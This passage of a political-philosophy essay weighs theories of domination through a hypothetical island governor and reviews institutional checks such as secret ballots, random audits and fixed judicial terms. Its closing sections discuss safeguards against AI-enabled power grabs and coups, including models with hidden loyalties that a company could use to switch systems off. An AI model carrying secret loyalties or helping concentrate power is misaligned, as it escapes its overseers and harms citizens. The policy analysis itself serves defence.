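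The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. They measure a person's freedom by the combinations of actions that other people would probably leave open to her. This already accounts for most of what is wrong with having a master. For example, the columnist may be able to criticise the governor or keep his salary, but he probably can't do both. Kramer also imagines a gentle giant who could easily rule his neighbours but wants only to live alone in the hills. If the giant is almost certain never to bother them, Kramer sees no reason to call them unfree.

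In practice, Carter and Kramer would often agree with Pettit. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that the governor or a successor will turn against the northern village. The chance that this happens at least once in fifty years is about 39 per cent. If an independent court would stop nine out of ten such attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 5 per cent.

They disagree when the risk is the same but only one case involves a master. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the governor will close the clinic, or a 1 per cent chance that a gang will form and burn it down. Pettit says the villagers should worry about probability in both cases, but have a further complaint about the governor because they are already in someone's power. Some writers who share Pettit's basic approach give probability a larger role. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*,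 describes unfreedom as exposure to a risk of arbitrary interference, and argues that it can depend on what people have good reason to believe about that risk.

This dispute depends on whether anything would still be wrong with the slave's situation if we were certain that his master would never interfere. People who think so should side with Pettit. But such certainty is hard to imagine, so the example may persuade us partly because we suspect the master will change.

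### Power or rank?

Niko Kolodny argues that Pettit's theory implies that domination is everywhere. Enough neighbours acting together could harm any islander, and any body strong enough to check the governor could also turn on individuals. In *Replies*, Kolodny calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of different concerns, including protection from invasion.

Pettit answers that a group has no power over anyone until its members know they can act together. Hostile racists in a café dominate a person who walks in if each knows that the others would back him up, but scattered strangers who have never thought of combining do not. He also argues that voters can control a government without being able to persecute a particular person, just as drivers can jointly follow the rules of the road without having a joint plan to attack cyclists. His answer seems right about unorganised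 neighbours but is less convincing about voters, who have sometimes elected governments that promised to persecute a minority.

Kolodny (2023) thinks the real complaint is about inferiority, because no one should stand above or below anyone else. As Pettit summarises the theory, unequal power is less objectionable if it is brief, limited to certain matters or easy to escape. The governor's power is none of these. Officials can avoid being anyone's superior if they use their power only for impersonal reasons, live under their own laws, answer to citizens and give everyone equal influence over decisions. The governor may meet the first two conditions, but not the others.

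In Kolodny's account, unequal power makes someone inferior only if it shows in how the two sides act or feel. Pettit objects that goodwill could then remove the problem without any change in the law. His example is Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald were entirely kind and regretted the power the law gave him over Nora, she might not be his inferior, but she would still depend on his will.

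Kolodny's theory has an advantage in the governor's case, though. He counts feeling grateful to a powerful person for using her power kindly as a form of submission. Many islanders feel this gratitude toward the governor, and her photographs of clinic openings encourage it. Kolodny's objection to her rule may therefore grow stronger the more they thank her, whereas Pettit's does not depend on how they feel about her.

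### Judging by results

Arneson (2004), in *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, opens with a line from a Bertolt Brecht play, "things belong to people who are good for them", and applies it to political power. A vote gives its holder some power over other people's lives, and he thinks only its results can justify anyone having that power. He accepts that democracy probably produces the most just results, but thinks this is uncertain and depends on circumstances.

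An opponent might say that people disagree about which results are just, so they should settle their disputes by a fair procedure such as voting. But people also disagree about which procedures are fair. The owner of a large farm, for example, might think that votes should depend on taxes paid.

The governor gets the best results by assumption, so Arneson's view gives no reason to object to her. That view doesn't make real rulers like her acceptable, because people must choose a system before they know who will run it, and autocrats with clearly good growth records are about as rare as they would be by luck alone. If Mill is right that powerlessness stunts people, that harm is also a result and counts against her.

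### Have people who were paid or persuaded consented?

The governor could reply that the islanders agreed to all this. The columnist took the job, and most voters like the governor. Whether this counts as consent depends on what each person gave up and how she obtained it.

The columnist had a secure post when she hired him and could have refused without hardship, so the deal was fair to him and he has no complaint. But his readers lost an independent critic and got nothing in return. An assembly member who sells his vote gives away even more of what isn't his, because the vote is power over other people.

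The auditor's agreement counts for less, because her staff's jobs depend on the governor's grant. Pettit wants the state to support people in need partly so that nobody can use their need to push them into contracts that would leave them dominated. Kant saw a similar problem but concluded that dependent people should not vote. He thought a wig-maker, who sells a product, was independent enough, while a barber, who sells only his labour, was not, though he admitted that the line was hard to draw. This is a harsh conclusion, because it would deny the vote to people who already have little other protection.

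Some agreements also bind children. Kant argued that no generation could make a church's doctrines permanent, because this would prevent its descendants from correcting mistakes. Suppose every islander lives to 80, ages are evenly spread, and everyone over 18 agrees to the governor's permanent rule. After 30 years, only 40 per cent of the population would have taken part in the decision, and after 62 years no one alive would have. Constitutions also bind people who never signed them, but later generations can usually amend a constitution.

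The hardest case is when people accept a ruler because of beliefs the ruler produced. Mill's good despot rules people whose minds her government has formed to accept it, much as in Lukes's third dimension of power. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as interference, so a governor who wins support with false accounts has already interfered with the islanders' choice. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power shouldn't count if that power produced the acceptance.

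But the governor may have told the truth, and she coerced nobody. Democratic schools also teach children to value democracy, so a belief isn't discredited just because the government taught it. It matters more whether people can hear the case against the belief and change their minds. If the governor owns the only newspaper, even an honest one, her popularity is weak evidence of consent.

### Voting to give up the vote

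Suppose the islanders hold a referendum on permanently giving up elections. In return, they and their descendants will each have a house, a comfortable income and medical care for life. The governor, and later her chosen successor, will make all the laws. Everyone is well informed, nobody needs the money, and every adult votes yes in a secret ballot.

The islanders would need some way to enforce the promise. If an independent court could make the governor pay, her power would be checked and the islanders would have kept part of theirs. Without such a court, their comfort would depend on the goodwill of the governor and her successors.

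Suppose the islanders accept the risk, and the governor keeps her word. On Arneson's view, the bargain is acceptable if people, including those not yet born, do better under it than they would have otherwise. Carter and Kramer would say the islanders have lost little freedom if the governor is very unlikely to stop anyone from doing what they want. Pettit would call them unfree from the day the bargain took effect, because a free vote can create a master just as a conquest can.

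Kolodny's answer is less clear. The islanders had equal influence over the referendum but would have none over later decisions. However, Pettit points out that Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is necessary, so a governor who strictly obeyed her own laws and acted only for impersonal reasons might not count as a superior.

Kant holds that nobody can contract away all their rights, since they would lose the right to make the contract. The islanders are giving up only one right, which he already denied to most adults, so this argument doesn't show whether the arrangement is wrong. His test for laws is more relevant. A law is just if a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would actually refuse, and he thought no people could agree to a hereditary ruling class. The governor's power would bind the other islanders' children even if her own didn't inherit it. Even so,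 Kant would forbid the islanders to rebel.

Mill accepts a temporary dictator who uses all her power to remove obstacles to freedom, but the islanders are accepting a permanent one in exchange for comfort. Mill also denies in *On Liberty* that people can sell themselves into slavery, because respect for someone's freedom can't require others to let him give it up.

Most of these objections would be weaker if the islanders could take back their votes by a simple majority every ten years. Children would no longer inherit a permanent bargain, and the governor would have to consider how people might vote. Tocqueville would still object that people who have stopped managing their own affairs choose their rulers badly. The islanders would have gone ten years without practice before each vote.

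## What could keep power divided?

Suppose the islanders like the governor and want to keep her, but also want to be able to remove her. They would need a separate protection against each of her methods, because a rule against buying votes doesn't protect an audit office that depends on a grant from her. They should also expect her to look for ways around the rules in good faith, since she may believe they keep her from helping people.

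### Hiding the vote from the buyer

A secret ballot made the island assembly much more expensive to buy, and it can protect ordinary voters too. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) tested this idea on Chile, where each party printed its own ballot papers until 1958. A farm worker who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper, so his landlord could easily find out. Many of these workers were *inquilinos*, permanent labourers who lived on the estate. Most were better off there than they would have been as migrant workers, so eviction was a serious threat.

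In Baland and Robinson's model, a landlord pays his workers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they work hard for fear of losing the job. The same fear lets him demand their votes at little extra cost. A party can therefore buy votes more cheaply from him than from independent farmers.

A May 1958 law introduced a single official ballot paper that listed every party. Baland and Robinson compared the 1957 and 1965 parliamentary elections in 246 municipalities. The vote share of the right-wing parties, which most landowners supported, fell by 30.3 percentage points where inquilinos were common and 16.2 points where they were rare. The 14.1-point difference is a rough estimate of how much the landlords' control had added to those parties' vote share.

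There were other changes in those years, including the rise of the Christian Democrats, who appealed to rural voters. But places with more inquilinos had leaned right to about the same extent in 1949, 1953 and 1957, and had stopped doing so by 1965. Bellemare's *Land and Politics* describes a follow-up study, which found that land prices fell by about 26 per cent in the areas where landlords had controlled the most votes, apparently because buyers had been paying for the votes as well as the land.

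Officials can sometimes work out how people voted even when the ballot is officially secret. In an earlier working paper, Baland and Robinson (2006) cite French ballots that officials could tell apart by the thickness, colour and size of the paper, a problem that lasted until 1913. The governor wouldn't need to identify individual ballots if the island published its results by village. She could repair roads first in the villages that supported her, much as Singapore's government promised to do with housing upgrades. To prevent this, officials could mix ballots from several villages before counting them, although this would make fraud at a single polling station harder to trace.

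Secrecy also protects only what people do in the polling booth. Baland and Robinson point out that an employer can still punish political activity he can see, such as joining a union or a demonstration. Standing for office is public too, so even a perfectly secret ballot would not have given the governor an opponent at the third election.

### Gifts and jobs

Officials in the American executive branch may generally accept gifts worth up to $20 at a time, and up to $50 a year from one source. Such a limit is easy to enforce but covers only the crudest payments. It would not cover the salary for the governor's columnist or the building for her auditors.

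Many governments also make officials wait before taking certain jobs. Former American senators, for example, may not lobby Congress for two years. A delay makes a future job only slightly less tempting. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, a two-year wait lowers the value of an offer by 19 per cent, and an employer can offset that with a 23 per cent higher salary. A much longer wait would deter more people from selling favours, but it would also deter people with useful experience from entering government. It's hard to measure how well any of these limits work, because there is no record of the favours they prevent.

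They also apply mainly to people leaving public office, while the governor brings her critics into government. The island could have an independent board fill senior posts by open competition, so she could no longer promise anyone a job. She could still encourage the columnist to apply, and he might be the best candidate.

### An auditor the governor can't starve

Britain's National Audit Office has most of the protections that the island's audit office lacks. Its head serves a single ten-year term, so he cannot hope for reappointment. The prime minister can nominate him only if the chair of a parliamentary committee, an opposition member, agrees. A commission of members of parliament examines the office's budget, and only a vote of both houses can remove the head. In Peru, by contrast, judges became cheap to bribe after a reform took away their job security.

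Fixed terms can also slow the capture of a court. If an island court has nine judges and one retires each year, a new governor needs five years to appoint a majority. If two-thirds of the assembly must approve each judge, she usually also needs the opposition's consent. For this reason, Germany chooses the judges of its constitutional court by two-thirds majorities in parliament.

A popular governor can get around both rules by winning elections. After nine years she would have appointed the whole court, and with six of the nine assembly seats she wouldn't need the opposition's consent. Singapore's ruling party has won more than two-thirds of the seats at every election since 1959. Appointment by rivals also depends on the opposition being independent. An opposition that owes its seats to the ruler, like Russia's "systemic" parties, would be unlikely to insist on an auditor the ruler disliked.

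### Separate owners and surprise audits

In Besley and Prat's model, the governor could afford to silence four newspapers but not five. That protection depends on the papers having separate owners. If three people bought all five, she could afford to silence them all, though islanders would still see five titles. A limit on how many outlets one person can own would keep the price of silencing the press high. The one television channel that Montesinos didn't buy shows how much a single independent owner can matter.

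The governor could get round an ownership limit by rescuing papers that are losing money. She might sincerely want a lively press, but each rescued editor would depend on her. A subsidy paid automatically according to circulation would be safer, provided she couldn't easily change the formula.

Newspapers also need something to report. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It drew 26 at first and later 50 or 60 at a time, and mayors had no say over whether or when the auditors came. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each place, checking accounts and inspecting building works, and the government published a summary of what they found.

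The audits were randomly timed, so Ferraz and Finan could measure how voters reacted in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008). They studied 373 municipalities whose mayors were eligible for re-election in 2004, and compared those audited before the election with those audited afterwards and found to be equally corrupt. About 43 per cent of mayors in the second group won re-election.

| What the auditors found | Effect on the mayor's chance of re-election |
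|---|---|
| All municipalities, whatever the finding | −3.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Two corruption violations | −7 points |
| Three corruption violations | almost −14 points |
| Two violations, with one local radio station | −11 points |
| No violations, with local radio | +17 points |

Voters seem to have expected some corruption and punished mayors only for more than the usual amount. The exact figures are uncertain because the estimates for two and three violations leave out eleven municipalities with extreme results and, even then, meet only a weak standard of statistical significance.

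An honest governor would have reason to welcome such audits, since a clean report could win her votes. So an audit can also strengthen a ruler who already has too much power. Auditors looking for stolen money would find nothing wrong with her grant to their own office. In Brazil, the federal government ran the lottery, which included only municipalities, so it offers little evidence about how to check a president.

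### Safeguards for AI

80,000 Hours and Forethought recommend similar safeguards against AI-enabled concentration of power. By December 2026, governments and companies had partly adopted several of them.

| Safeguard | What had been adopted | What the proposals would add |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's SB 53 (2025) makes large developers publish safety plans and reports on new models | Disclosure of how developers use their own computing power and AI systems |
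| Outside access | California's rules for auditors; voluntary audits under the White House accord | Access to the strongest systems for legislatures, courts and several independent auditors |
| Whistleblowing | SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers | Wider protection, including for staff who report bids for power |
| AI that follows the law | Some developers' own written rules for their models | Binding rules for AI that governments use |
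| Public understanding | Private fact-checking and forecasting tools | Better tools that courts, journalists and citizens can all use |

To detect co-optation, it is more useful for developers to disclose how they use their models than what the models can do. A report that a model is persuasive doesn't reveal whether its developer is using a hundred thousand copies of it to persuade legislators. Early disclosure also helps. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites evidence that AI rules concentrate on systems already in use, when design choices are hard to reverse.

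If a system is too dangerous to release widely, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing it with trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors. A legislature could then test a company's economic forecasts with an equally capable model. This protection would be weak if the company could cut off access during a dispute, so the legislature would need a contract that guarantees access or the ability to run the model on its own computers.

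Whistleblower laws depend on people who know what is going on and can report it. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar worries that automation could remove the employees who might object, without any good way for AI systems to report wrongdoing in their place. The laws may also fail to protect reports about a model that slightly favours its maker when advising regulators, because this may break no law and cause no catastrophe.

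Hadshar is enthusiastic about training government AI to follow the law, an idea that Cullen O'Keefe and others have developed at the Institute for Law & AI. Companies can already write similar limits into their models' instructions. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that forbids them to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate power. But Anthropic can rewrite its constitution, just as a governor with a loyal assembly can rewrite the law. AI that obeys the law therefore protects people best where changing the law requires the consent of someone independent.

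Of all these measures, Hadshar most favours tools that help people understand events, because they would be useful however power became concentrated. They might include AI for checking facts and forecasting the effects of policies. She admits that some could backfire, since a tool that helps citizens coordinate also helps people planning a coup.

80,000 Hours warns that people in authority could remove safeguards that get in their way. They could also take control of those safeguards. One reader of Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups imagined leaders responding to the danger by appointing their allies to supervise AI companies. On the island, the governor might create a well-designed AI safety board and put the port director in charge of it.

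### Promises the governor can't take back

A sincere governor has her own reasons to want limits, because she can't be sure what her successor will do or what she herself will want in twenty years. But a limit works only if she can't cancel it. Otherwise she will cancel it when she no longer wants to obey it, which is when the islanders need it most. This is the commitment problem again, and she can solve it only by giving someone else the power to enforce the limit.

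The governor could put an expiry date on her powers, so that they lapse unless others vote to renew them. Expiry dates often fail because renewal becomes routine. The American Congress set sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent a few months later. The island could make each renewal harder than the last by requiring votes from five of the nine assembly members the first time, six the second and seven the third. A governor with a loyal assembly would still win the early votes easily.

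She could also give a veto to someone outside her reach. For decades after independence, Singapore let a court in London, the Privy Council, hear final appeals. In 1988 the court ruled in favour of J. B. Jeyaretnam, an opposition politician whom Singapore had barred from practising law, and said he had suffered a grievous injustice. Singapore restricted such appeals the next year and abolished them in 1994. Its government argued, reasonably, that an independent country should have its own highest court. But the episode shows that an outside veto doesn't bind a government that can abolish it alone. A treaty that required another country's consent to any change would be harder to escape.

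Some ways of sharing wealth also bind a ruler more than others. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend, and in 2016 Alaska's governor cut the payment by about half to save money. The island's governor could bind herself more tightly by giving every islander voting shares in the harbour company, because taking back property is harder than lowering a payment. But people can sell shares. When Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, many poor people quickly sold theirs, and a few buyers gained control of large companies. Shares that nobody could sell would prevent this, but they would be less useful to a family that needed money now.

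AI companies could promise to share their gains too. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a contract in which a company commits to give away part of its profits if they become enormous relative to the world economy. A contract is stronger than the OpenAI foundation's spending promise because a court can enforce it. But that works only if somebody has the right to sue and courts can still enforce judgments against a company that rich. Companies would therefore need to sign early, while the promise costs little and the courts are still strong.

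### Who gains from the remedy?

Some measures only change which group is most likely to take control. Checking models for secret loyalties, for example, would make it harder for a company to plant obedient systems in a government. But Hadshar points out that a well-meaning company might use a hidden loyalty to switch its systems off if a president tried to use them in a coup. Removing that loyalty would also remove a check on the president. Closer government oversight of AI companies also gives officials more opportunities to misuse the companies' systems.

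An American executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. This could protect officials from biased advice, but it also lets the government decide which answers count as neutral and withhold contracts from companies that disagree. A court or a body that includes the opposition could make that judgement with less conflict of interest.

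80,000 Hours fears that publicizing the risk of AI-enabled power grabs could give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which each group tries to take power before its rivals do. It suggests using less hostile language and working more on defences, such as audits, than on detailed accounts of how someone might succeed. But this caution would make it harder to build the broad coalition against concentrated power on which Hadshar's hopes partly rest.

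### Dangerous technology in few hands

The hardest conflict, which Herd raised, arises if powerful AI lets many people build weapons that nobody can defend against. Instead of controlling the AI, governments could try to control the weapons' ingredients, as they do with nuclear material. But if the ingredients became cheap and common, this might take as much surveillance as controlling the AI would. Some concentration of power may therefore be necessary.

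Even so, dangerous systems can be kept few without putting one person in charge of them. Suppose five people hold keys to such a system, and each has a 10 per cent chance of having been co-opted by someone who wants to misuse it. Each also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to turn the key in an emergency.

| Keys needed to run the system | Chance that co-opted keyholders can misuse it | Chance that wrongful refusals block it |
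|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three keys keeps both dangers below 1 per cent, but only if the keyholders are independent of one another. If the governor appointed all five, or controlled all their salaries, winning over three would be little harder than winning over one. The keyholders would have to owe their jobs to different people, ideally rivals. They would also need authority over dangerous uses of the system, but not over what it tells the public. In the next emergency, a well-meaning governor could still argue that five keyholders were too slow to deal with it, and she might be right.
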